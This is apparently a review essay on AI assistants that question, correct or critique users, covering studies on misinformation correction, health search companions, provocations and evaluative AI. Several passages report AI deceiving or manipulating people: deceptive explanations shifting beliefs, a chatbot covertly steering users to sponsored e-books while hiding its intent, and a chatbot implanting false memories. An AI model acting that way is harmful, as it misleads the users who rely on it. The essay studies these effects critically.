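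Direct correction also works on strongly held beliefs. Rani and colleagues modelled their chatbot on one that Costello, Pennycook and Rand used in 2024 to argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. People explained why they believed a theory, and the chatbot answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting evidence against the theory. This suggests people changed their minds because of the facts, which questions alone would not have given them.

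A more direct comparison also favours short answers. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested several ways for an AI to respond to someone evaluating a claim. Socratic questioning was among the slowest and did not significantly improve people's accuracy. More concise responses, such as a short explanation, produced larger gains. Participants especially disliked responses that asked questions, and one wanted an answer with "no additional questions". But they named Socratic questioning among the responses that made them reflect most, and that may be partly why they disliked it, even though reflection is its purpose.

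This seems to contradict Danry and colleagues, who found that questions did better than explanations. The tasks may explain the difference. People can work out from a statement itself whether its conclusion follows from its reason, so a question can be all the help they need. To judge whether a news story is true, they usually need facts they do not have. An assistant can ask what would count as good evidence that a vote took place in Kyrgyzstan, but someone still has to find that evidence.

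The main weakness of direct correction is that it depends on the assistant being right. Rani and colleagues began with 55 news items and removed the six that their chatbot misjudged. If those items had been kept, the chatbot would presumably have argued just as persuasively for the wrong answer on about one item in nine, and the 21-point gain would have been smaller. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 589 participants in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations also increased belief in false headlines more than an AI label of "true" with no explanation did.

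Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which strengthens the case for letting them correct people directly. But people also come across false claims when they have no assistant to ask, and an assistant's operator may want to mislead them. Rani and colleagues suggest combining immediate correction with separate training in critical thinking. They cite earlier experiments in which lessons on common fallacies made people better at detecting fake news. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) proposes teaching such lessons through Socratic questioning. With both correction and training, people could get a quick answer about the story they are reading and practise their judgment when nothing urgent depends on it.

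## Two assistants for health questions: one refuses to answer, one answers while it asks

Researchers at two German universities built a search companion for people who look up a treatment online and may not know how to tell a reliable source from a poor one. It coaches them in checking sources and never answers the medical question. Google built its Wayfinding AI for people who look up a symptom and may not know which details about themselves matter. It asks about their circumstances and gives its best answer so far at every turn.

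The companion annoyed many users, and people who used it seem to have answered fewer questions correctly than people with an ordinary search page. People liked the Wayfinding AI's questions, but the experiment comparing it with an ordinary chatbot did not measure whether participants reached correct answers.

### A companion beside a wrong summary

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked each of 261 people one yes-or-no question about a treatment: whether antioxidants help women with reduced fertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (stretching the spine) helps low back pain. According to Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, melatonin works and the other two do not. Participants searched for as long as they liked, then answered and rated their confidence.

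The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of a search page. The first showed ordinary links. The second added an AI summary above the links, as many search engines now do. The third had the same kind of summary and a window for chatting with the companion.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summary from the search results, but it was instructed to give an incorrect answer whenever a participant searched for the answer to the medical question. This made overreliance easy to detect, because people who simply believed the summary would get the question wrong.

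The companion ran on the same model. It introduced itself as a "Digital Literacy Copilot" and coached people in methods that professional fact-checkers use, such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it, and looking over the whole list of results before opening any. The companion had access only to what people typed into the chat, not to their searches, the results or the summary, so it could not warn them that the summary was wrong.

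| | Plain search | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Searches per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The summary clearly did harm. The companion was meant to get people to look beyond the summary, but fewer than half of its users opened any web page. Of its 92 users, 89 wrote to it, usually before they had searched for anything, and the chats lasted about three minutes on average. The researchers expected the whole study to take seven minutes and paid people £1 for it, so three minutes of coaching probably used up much of the time people were willing to spend.

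Bink and colleagues predicted that the companion would lead people to view more results, but their planned test found no significant difference between the groups. The averages they report (2.00 pages with plain search, 1.88 with the summary and 1.62 with the companion) match their total of 311 clicks only if those averages exclude participants who opened no pages. Across all participants, the averages are about 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7 pages, so people with the companion opened fewer than half as many pages on average as people with plain search.

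Across the three groups, 62% of the people who opened at least one result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened none. Reading seems to have helped, though this is only a correlation, and careful people may both read more and answer better. The result is still awkward for a tool meant to get people to compare sources.

The companion's general advice also didn't address the search results' bias towards "yes". About 40% of the snippets under the links gave only a "yes" to the medical question, and about 19% gave only a "no". Participants' clicks widened this gap, with 56% of first clicks after each search going to snippets with only a "yes" and under 2% to snippets with only a "no". They answered the melatonin question correctly 89% of the time, but the antioxidant and traction questions, where the right answer was "no", only 42% and 33% of the time. A warning that search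 results tend to favour treatments might have helped more than advice about reliable sources, though nobody has tried it.

### Did the companion restore accuracy?

The published figures do not support Bink and colleagues' claim that the companion's users "matched baseline levels", meaning that they did as well as people with plain search, despite seeing the same wrong summary. Matching that baseline would mean that the companion had undone the summary's harm.

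The companion's users were 13.7 percentage points less accurate than people with plain search. After adjustment for the topic and people's familiarity with it, the difference had a p-value of .043. This was not statistically significant, because the researchers were testing four hypotheses and therefore required a p-value below .0125, a quarter of the usual .05.

This is a sensible precaution against reporting a difference that isn't there, but it doesn't help show that two groups are the same, because a stricter threshold makes a real difference easier to miss. To establish that the companion restored accuracy, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a gap would be unimportant, then show that the true gap was probably smaller. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the true gap between about zero and 28 points. The summary alone lowered accuracy by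 about 23 points, so the data are compatible with the companion undoing all of the harm or none of it.

It is also uncertain whether the companion helped at all. Its users were 9 points more accurate than people who had only the summary, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The best guess is that it made up for some of the damage. The paper's abstract says that the companion did not significantly improve people's answers, which is more cautious than the wording in the discussion.

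People who used the companion were less confident by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily have produced (p = .298). Still, the discussion also suggests that they were less confident because they had become more aware of what they did not know. That would be a benefit, given how confident people become with bad AI advice.

No group had the companion without the wrong summary, so we don't know whether it helps or hinders people using an ordinary search page. Participants also didn't search again later without the companion. Coaching in how to check sources should help mostly in later searches, so a single question is a hard and arguably unfair test of it.

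### "Can you tell me?"

The paper's title comes from a participant who asked the companion for the answer. Many others also asked for it, some by pasting in the question they had been given. Another participant told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". People who exchanged only one message with the companion typically asked their question, learned that it would not answer, and left. In feedback afterwards, one person called its questions "tedious and time consuming", and others asked for an option to get the answer.

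Some of the companion's users liked it for the same reason. One wrote that it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking", and another wrote that being asked rather than told felt like active learning. Some described sound methods in the chat, such as looking up the organisation behind a website. Others had learned unsound ones, and one participant took a secure web connection as a sign that a site was trustworthy. A teacher would want to know about that kind of mistake, which would never come up if the assistant simply answered.

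Bink and colleagues suggest that longer conversations went with better answers, but the association could be due to chance (p = .105), even after excluding one-message chats and unusually long ones. People who stay in a conversation with a demanding coach are also likely to be more interested in the question already, which may explain any difference in their answers.

### How the Wayfinding AI came to answer while it asks

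Google's project began with the observation that people often leave out what a doctor would need to know. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with a total of 163 people, who brought their own questions about health problems such as migraines, rib pain and tinnitus. In the first three studies, people tried prototypes in hour-long interviews, and the design changed after each study.

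The first two prototypes were for people trying to find the cause of a symptom. One answered at once and then asked questions. The other had to ask four to ten questions before it gave any answer. Eight of the ten participants preferred the second. One participant compared it to talking to a doctor and felt more confident because the assistant "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

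People therefore do not always mind an assistant that holds back its answer. But ten people in an interview with a researcher are likely to be more patient than someone alone with a phone. Many of them also wanted to know how to manage their condition, and getting that information took extra prompting. Questions about managing a known condition often need less background. For the next version, the researchers returned to an assistant that answers immediately and also asks questions.

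As a result, only one of ten participants in the second study directly answered any of the assistant's questions. The answers had become long, and the questions sometimes came at the end and sometimes in the middle, where people who were skimming missed them. One participant noticed the questions but took them for "rhetorical questions to consider" rather than requests for information.

The third study tried two layouts, one with the questions below the answer and the other with the answer in a separate column. Six people preferred two columns, four preferred one column, and one was undecided. Everybody wanted the answer to be visible rather than hidden behind a button.

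The final version shows the conversation and the assistant's questions in the left column and the best answer so far in the right. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025), Google's own account, adds that the assistant asks up to three questions per turn and explains how the user's latest reply has changed the answer. For example, someone who asks about a puzzling test result immediately gets a general explanation, along with a question about recent infections, surgery or injuries. If they mention an infection, the assistant revises the explanation and tells them why. If they ignore the question, they still have the general explanation.

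### What the comparison measured

In the fourth study, 130 American adults discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes with each. In the conversations that people shared with the researchers, the first reply contained a clarifying question 88% of the time with the Wayfinding AI and 8% of the time with Gemini.

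When people compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its understanding of their goal and its tailoring of the conversation. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or whether it helped them achieve their goal, and they did not prefer it for a future question. That last result is the study's closest measure of whether people would adopt the assistant, and it suggests that people can value good questions without wanting to switch assistants to get them.

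Conversations averaged 4.51 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.69 with ordinary Gemini. The whole difference came from people trying to explain a symptom, who averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. Conversations on other topics were shorter with the Wayfinding AI, though that could be chance. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for from an assistant that asks for details when they matter. However, the two assistants differed in layout as well as behaviour, so Sayres and colleagues cannot tell how much of the preference was for the questions and how much was for the second column.

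The study measured satisfaction, preference and how the conversations developed, but not whether the answers were accurate, or whether people understood them or made better decisions about their health.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later Google experiment, provides some evidence on accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most chatbots. Two versions asked the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when a symptom began, where it is and how severe it is. The last two built on the Wayfinding AI and chose their own questions. One of these gave a provisional list of possible diagnoses at every turn, and the other only at the end.

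The researchers counted an assistant's list of five diagnoses as accurate if it included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the one that let the user lead, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. One of the four also gave provisional lists, so giving an answer early does not seem to cancel the benefit of asking questions. The standard questions worked at least as well as those the assistant chose (77.5% and 72.1% accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance).

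This is good evidence that questions improve an assistant's answers, though only about one participant in eleven reported a diagnosis that the researchers could use. It does not show that questions improve the user's judgment, because a participant could have answered every question and received an excellent list, yet had no better idea of how to assess it.

### Clarifying questions and teaching questions

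The two assistants' questions look alike but have different purposes. A clarifying question asks for something the user knows and the assistant does not, such as whether a rash itches, and the assistant then does the reasoning. A teaching question asks for something the assistant could easily supply, such as how to find out who runs a website, because the user is supposed to benefit from working it out.

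Clarifying questions matter because people are poor at guessing what to report. Breda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models identified the right condition about 95% of the time when they were given a written case, but only about 35% of the time when members of the public described the same cases to them in conversation. The models did worse in conversation because they lacked facts that the written cases included.

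A clarifying question gets the user a better answer within seconds. It is usually easy to answer, since people can tell, for example, whether they itch. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that users in a shopping experiment were willing to answer between 11 and 21 questions on average while a system narrowed down which product they wanted. However, 12 to 17% of their replies contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. An assistant that reasons correctly from a mistaken reply will still go wrong, which is a reason to let users see what it has concluded from their replies.

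A teaching question helps only people who will face a similar problem again, and any benefit comes later. The question can also be hardest to answer for the people who need it most. The participant who complained that they would not need the companion if they knew the answer had a point, because someone who has never learned to judge a source cannot easily say how they would do it. The fencing tutor could fall back on smaller questions and had the correct equation, while the search companion had no access to the page and nothing to check replies against.

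This probably explains most of the difference in how people reacted. People liked the first Google prototype even though it made them wait at least four turns for an answer, so delay alone was not the problem. They could see why the assistant asked about their symptoms, and they expected an answer at the end. The companion's users had to work on something they had not asked to learn and then find the answer themselves. They also had less reason to care, because the researchers had assigned them the question, while Google's participants were asking about their own health. Students who only want to finish an exercise may avoid an AI tutor's guidance for similar reasons.

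The Wayfinding AI is popular, but it mostly collects context for its own answer, like an assistant that asks for a budget before recommending a washing machine. Its popularity doesn't make it a better example of joint inquiry. Users may learn which details matter, and they can watch the answer change as they supply them, which is more than most chatbots offer. But the assistant still draws the conclusion, whereas the search companion leaves that to users, who do it rather badly on the evidence so far.

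A combined design seems worth trying. It would ask clarifying questions, give a provisional answer and then suggest one quick check, such as spending a minute comparing the answer with the page of a named health service. Users would get the answer they wanted, and the teaching would take less of their time.

### Questions that steer

An assistant that asks questions influences the result by choosing what to ask. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes asking an assistant to suggest a restaurant. It asks whether the user wants meat or fish, whether the place should be elegant or informal, and what the budget is. The questions are all reasonable, but the user is left feeling that the assistant made the choice. Banchio worries about assistants whose owners earn more from some choices than from others.

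*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models this mathematically. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user does not yet know the individual options, but can sense how good each group is on average and picks the better one. The assistant then divides that group, and the process repeats until one option is left.

Suppose a user would rate four restaurants 9, 6, 2 and 1 out of ten after eating at them, and only the one rated 6 serves fish. If the assistant first asks "meat or fish?", the user picks fish, because the fish restaurant rates 6 and the meat restaurants average 4, and never hears of the best restaurant. Now suppose the restaurants rated 9 and 6 are informal and the other two are elegant. If the assistant first asks "informal or elegant?", the user picks informal, because that group averages 7.5 and the elegant group averages 1.5,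 and then chooses the restaurant rated 9. An assistant that earns a commission from the fish restaurant therefore has a reason to ask about fish first.

The user has no reason to suspect anything, since they chose the group that was better for them at each step. But steering has a limit in this model, because the group the user picks is always at least as good on average as the set it came from. The final choice therefore can't be worse than the average of all the options, which is 4.5 here, so no series of questions could lead the user to the restaurants rated 2 or 1.

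That limit is less reassuring in medicine because it depends on people being able to sense which group of options is better for them. This is plausible when they are choosing dinner, but much less so when they are choosing a treatment. The model is also purely theoretical, and the researchers did not test it on users.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave sponsored books promoted placement, 22.4% of people chose one, barely above the 20% expected from random choice. When the chatbot promoted them, 61.2% did, and the great majority did not notice the promotion. A chatbot can praise a book as well as ask about tastes, so we don't know how much of this effect questions alone could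 produce.

The wording of a question can also change what people report, even when no one is trying to sell anything. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, review recordings of medical visits and describe how doctors phrase questions about serious or unusual symptoms so that the expected answer is "no", as in "You're not coughing up blood, right?" Patients also steer doctors by pushing back in their replies. One parent, asked whether a boy was coughing a lot, answered that it was not a lot "but it sounds deep". Replies like this can lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately.

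A chatbot's suggestive questions can even affect memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot asked witnesses misleading questions and confirmed their mistaken answers. The witnesses formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered misleading questions in a written survey. This chatbot was designed to mislead, but an assistant that has settled on a diagnosis too early might ask about that condition's symptoms in a similarly leading way, then treat the replies as confirmation.

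### Possible remedies

Disclosure looks like a weak remedy. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When they instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten people detected the promotion.

Banchio's article proposes randomness as a way to make an assistant work for people whose tastes it does not know, and as a reason for caution about demands for full transparency. In its mathematical model, however, randomness protects the assistant's owner rather than the user. The owner doesn't know what the user likes, so a fixed order of recommendations can earn it almost nothing in the worst case. Choosing the order at random guarantees the owner a minimum share of the most it could have earned, which is a third when there are four restaurants. The owner may have a good aim, such as safety or a variety of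 viewpoints, but the guarantee still applies to that aim and not to the user's.

In Banchio and colleagues' model, if users know nothing about the options an assistant leaves out and have nowhere else to go, the most profitable policy is to show them only the option that pays best. If users may leave for something better and the owner can't tell when they would, the most profitable policy gives every option some chance of appearing. This is a reason to make switching easy and to let users see the full list whenever they want. In the restaurant example, a user who could look at all four places individually would not be misled by the averages.

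The Fitbit experiment suggests another safeguard for health assistants, which is to use a fixed list of questions. Standard medical-history questions led to diagnoses about as accurate as those from questions the assistant made up as it went along. Doctors and regulators can read a fixed list in advance, and an assistant that follows one has much less room to lead the user, but some of the questions will be irrelevant to the person answering.

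The Wayfinding AI's second column may help too. It always shows the provisional answer, so users can see how each reply changes it, and they can change a reply to see whether the answer depends on it. Outside testers could do the same on a larger scale by presenting one case many times, varying the order and wording of the questions, and checking whether the advice stays the same.

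## Critical comments beside AI output in office work and writing

An AI assistant can attach short critical comments, called provocations, to its own output. In small studies, people said these comments made them think, and some changed their plans as a result. Researchers have not yet shown that the comments lead to better work, and busy users can easily ignore them.

### Sarkar's case for an AI that challenges

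Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar argued for this approach in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, a 2024 essay in Communications of the ACM. The essay opens with a history professor asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replies that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. Checking this reply for factual errors would not help a reader much. A historian would want to know whose consensus it is, which sources it rests on and who disagrees, but many readers would not think to ask.

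Sarkar wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that looks for thin arguments, hidden assumptions and neglected alternatives. The strictest version criticises the user's work and drafts nothing. In the essay, Sarkar also imagines a chatbot that answers the Jefferson question and adds questions to help the reader assess the answer, and Sarkar's later experiments used this milder version. Sarkar is encouraged by a reading program that periodically asked students questions, such as what image they had formed from the text, and lastingly improved their comprehension. Sarkar accepts that office workers have different needs from students and that constant criticism would frustrate them.

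Sarkar also worked with Hao-Ping Lee and others on a 2025 survey of knowledge workers. As Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) summarise it, people who were more confident in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities kept scrutinising its output. The survey relied on self-reports, and its correlations do not show that confidence in AI reduces critical thinking. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less scrutiny.

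### A comment on a charity shortlist

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the user loads a spreadsheet, such as a list of charities applying for grants, and types a goal, such as "Prioritize children". A language model then proposes factors for ranking the charities. Each factor appears on a card with a criterion, a level of importance and, in a yellow box, one or two sentences on the factor's weaknesses. The user can edit, apply or delete the card. When the user applies a card, the model decides which charities meet the criterion and gives each of them 1 point for a factor of high importance, 0.66 for medium and 0.33 for low.

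One card gave medium importance to grant size and favoured larger grants. Its comment read, "Larger grants may not always mean more impact on children", and suggested also considering the project's efficiency and scope. Suppose two charities each earn 1 point for mentioning children. One earns another 0.66 for requesting a large sum, and the other earns 0.66 for describing its plans in detail, so they tie at 1.66. If the user lowers the importance of grant size because of the comment, the first charity drops to 1.33 and the second moves ahead. But the user may equally decide that large projects do help more children and leave the card as it is.

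One participant first saw a comment as "just a warning" but later said it had helped counter their own bias, the assumption that impact grows in proportion to the size of a grant.

### What a study of 24 people can show

Drosos and colleagues gave the tool to 24 spreadsheet users, half of whom saw the comments. In each group, six people shortlisted charities and six picked bad films for a family movie night. The sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants thought aloud as they worked.

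The comments clearly led some participants to think further, though the measurements are less encouraging. One participant decided to search for more keywords, and another added a factor they had not considered. Some ended with more questions than they started with, which one called "not necessarily a bad thing".

| | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the tool, whole group | 155 | 152 |
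| Overlap between people's charity shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Overlap between people's film shortlists | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Score on a standard reflection questionnaire, out of 5 | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Agreement that they had considered that the AI could be wrong, out of 5 | 3.08 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, but with 12 people per group, the study had just a 47% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 SD, which is a large effect. The true difference would have to be 1.2 SD for that chance to reach the usual 80%. The nonsignificant results are therefore weak evidence that the comments did nothing.

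The lower overlap between shortlists would be encouraging if a larger study also found it. Drosos and colleagues worry that AI makes people's work more alike, and they cite experiments in which writers and consultants who used AI produced less varied ideas. But a more unusual shortlist is not necessarily better, and the study could not test whether the comments improved anyone's choices because neither task had a correct answer.

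The last row is awkward for the approach, because people who saw criticism of the AI's suggestions were less likely to say they had considered that the AI could be wrong. This could be a chance result, since one or two of the 30 questions in the two reflection questionnaires would probably show a significant difference even if the comments had no effect. But three did, and in all three the people with comments gave the answer that suggests less thought or less need for it. Drosos and colleagues suggest that people may have over-relied on the comments themselves. That seems plausible, because someone who sees a warning on every card may feel that the suggestions have already been questioned for them.

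The paper's claim that provocations "help restore critical thinking" rests on what people said while they worked. This is reasonable evidence that a comment can make someone think, but people thinking aloud will naturally talk about whatever is on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that they are invested in the idea and say they discarded many of their initial themes to guard against bias.

### Making people examine the AI's plan

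Users can skip a comment in a yellow box, so Ghosh and colleagues tested exercises that people had to complete. An earlier experiment had found that this technique, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance on AI recommendations but annoyed people. The new experiment applied it to the plans that many assistants now show before or alongside their work.

The researchers gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, did their group's exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. There were four groups:

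- The control group just clicked "Proceed".
- The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in taking it, either by picking from a list or in their own words.
- The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.

One participant in separate interviews had skimmed a draft and did not know how to begin checking it. The assumptions exercise helped by sending them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the materials.

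Overreliance, measured as failure to notice the mistake in a flawed draft, was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference between those two groups was significant (p = .008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. These results therefore do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance." The what-if exercise may have made people less careful, perhaps by distracting them from the mistake.

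Ghosh and colleagues also ran a second analysis of how often people judged the drafts correctly, adjusting for the task and for people's habits of thought. Puzzlingly, the order of the groups was exactly reversed.

| Exercise | People | Rank for accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
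| What-if | 50 | 4th | 58% |

The most likely explanation is that the second analysis counted mistakes instead of correct judgments. The relative difficulty of the tasks also reversed, with flawed drafts harder to judge before adjustment and easier after it. If the second analysis did count mistakes, adjusted accuracy was 67% with the assumptions exercise and 48% with no exercise, which would be a useful gain. But the paper gives p = .002 for that difference in one place and p = .33 in another, so it is hard to know how reliable the gain is.

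Ghosh and colleagues treated a change in a person's readiness rating as a sign that the person had reconsidered their trust in the AI. People in the assumptions group changed their ratings more often than the control group, though not reliably after adjustment for individual differences. The measure counted changes in either direction, so it cannot show whether people came to trust the AI more or less, or whether the change was justified.

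The exercises seem to have taken little effort. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, although people found doing both exercises more mentally demanding than doing the assumptions exercise alone. They also rated the combination as the most helpful, even though it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Of the 12 people interviewed, who tried each exercise separately, six preferred assumptions, four preferred what-if, and one, who said the what-if exercise "interrupted my thought process", preferred neither.

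### Feeling that one understands

People may also skip a critical comment because they already feel they understand the answer. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. Although the title refers to knowledge work, the 85 participants were mostly university students. Each used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins, then rated their own understanding and answered a question that a researcher graded.

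One chatbot gave full answers in the usual way. The table shows how much better people scored with each of the others.

| Chatbot | What it did | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-back | Asked users to put its explanation into their own words, then corrected them | 0.74 SD | 0.70 SD |
| Contrast | Offered counterarguments and plausible wrong answers to respond to | 0.32 SD | 0.74 SD |
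| Guided hints | Led users step by step and withheld the solution at first | 0.56 SD | 1.14 SD |

With about 21 people per group, only the gain from guided hints on the puzzle was statistically reliable. The contrast chatbot is the closest of the three to a provocation, but its advantage on both tasks could be due to chance.

The gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they scored was largest with the standard chatbot. Its users rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3, and they scored 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. People who had to explain the concept back rated themselves slightly lower, at 4.32, and scored 2.36 out of 3. Finding out that one cannot explain something is a good way to correct overconfidence, and it works even if the AI is wrong about what is missing. The size of the gap is only approximate because self-ratings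 and test marks use different scales.

The standard chatbot also differed from the others in ways unrelated to questions, as it gave longer answers and lacked their buttons for summaries and quizzes. Time may also have affected the results. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the explain-back group finished the concept task faster than the standard group, but the signs in their results table suggest that it took longer. The groups did not differ significantly in workload, trust or rating of the experience, so the demanding chatbots did not obviously put people off.

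### Comments that draw on knowledge of the subject

The comments in the shortlisting tool varied considerably in quality. On a card that favoured charities with specific proposals, the comment was "Detailed descriptions may not always correlate with effectiveness". That could be said of almost any factor, and it gives the user nothing to check. The comment on past performance was more useful because it identified a specific risk of bias towards established organisations. A participant with no expertise in charities said they had not considered that newer charities might have had no chance to build a record.

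von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, describe two tools that draw on knowledge of a field to raise points of this kind. ArtBot discusses works of art with the user, drawing on art-historical and curatorial texts. Instead of just asking for a justification, it might ask whether the user's interpretation changes if they know that the work dates from a time of revolution. The user learns a relevant fact but has to decide what it means for the picture.

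Privy helps people who build AI products identify privacy risks, using published classifications of such risks. It phrases possible remedies as questions, such as how to design a feature so that people regularly review their sharing settings. Both tools require users to contribute some of their own ideas before they get more help.

Von Davier and colleagues speculate that generic prompts such as "Why?" would have produced less reflection. The original evaluations compared ArtBot (13 people) and the AI version of Privy (12 people) with alternatives that did not use AI. Nobody has compared expert comments with generic ones on the same task.

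Even when the comments drew on knowledge of the field, experts sometimes found them condescending or redundant, while novices sometimes treated the tools as authorities and may have given their suggestions too much weight. In the shortlisting study, too, a participant said that for someone with expertise a comment could be "just a reflection" of what they already knew. A good comment therefore depends on the reader's knowledge as well as the subject, but none of these tools adjusted to what the reader knew.

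*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that makes its comments specific in another way, by tying them to the user's own text. It reviews essays that people have written themselves, so it is closer to Sarkar's pure provocateur. A language model maps which reasons support which claims, including reasons that work only in combination, and then checks each link. If a link looks weak, a chatbot asks the writer how that reason supports the claim. Once the writer has put the problem into words, the chatbot leaves a reminder in the text. Another version simply highlights the flaws and explains them.

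Such precise questions are useful only if the model interprets the essay correctly. In tests, the links it found overlapped by 91.2% with those marked by human annotators, and it correctly judged whether one sentence followed from another 87% of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge one or two links on average in an essay with ten. The 87% figure comes from pairs of single sentences, though, so the error rate for real essays could be higher or lower.

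Only seven people have tried the tool in a pilot, and four of them used the chatbot. One of the four complained that it "asked a question which was answered in the subsequent sentences", but added that arguing with it had encouraged them to develop the point. Writers on a deadline might find such questions more frustrating.

### Will people keep reading the comments?

Participants in the shortlisting study compared the comments to cookie notices and licence agreements, which people routinely ignore. One was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it" and expected to skip any comment that offered nothing to act on. Another thought the comments could put people off during "a quick and dirty job" but would be very useful in a large project. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, users of the contrast chatbot saw an average of 2.5 optional challenges per task and answered only about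 0.8 of them.

These were single sessions with unfamiliar tools, and a researcher was watching. People who see similar comments at work every day will probably read fewer of them, just as students wrote to Khanmigo after only a minority of their mistakes. But nobody has followed users of provocations for weeks or months to check.

Requiring a response is one way to stop people from skipping critical comments. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people in the assumptions group had to examine only one step of each plan, but on average they examined several. However, they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, and someone who just wants to send a report has less reason to be thorough. People can also complete a compulsory exercise without giving it much thought.

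Participants in the shortlisting study also suggested other features, such as a button that carries out the comment's advice. This would save time, but a user who clicks it without thinking has just accepted a second AI suggestion in place of the first. A better idea was to show examples from the spreadsheet where a factor goes wrong. A promising charity that the keyword search had missed, for instance, would give the user something specific to judge.

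Another participant proposed showing only the most important factors and their comments. The prototype put a comment on every card, good or bad, so users couldn't use the presence of a comment to tell which suggestions to distrust. An assistant that commented only on its doubtful suggestions would waste less of their time and might hold their attention for longer. But users might take the absence of a comment as approval, and an assistant reviewing its own work may well miss its mistakes.

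## Evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation

A provocation criticises an answer the AI has already given. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems that support decisions should often give no answer. Instead, the user names a possible decision and the system sets out the evidence for and against it. Miller called this evaluative AI.

In the first controlled test, people who saw evidence for and against each option repeated fewer of the system's mistakes than people who saw its recommendation, but they missed more of its correct answers. A second test found no benefit. The usefulness of this approach therefore depends heavily on how often the system is wrong, because withholding a recommendation that is nearly always right will usually make decisions worse.

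### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence never tells you what to do, but asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it, and will do the same for any alternative. Miller asked an audience of over a hundred people which friend they preferred, and all but three chose Prudence. People may still make better decisions with Bluster.

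Most AI decision support gives a recommendation and an explanation. Miller objects that people tend either to ignore the recommendation or to fixate on it, and that the explanation only defends the recommendation. Research suggests that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then test each one. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

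Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to deliberate and are accountable for what they decide. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise describes it as suitable for expert fields such as medicine and law. Miller's paper does not test the proposal. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

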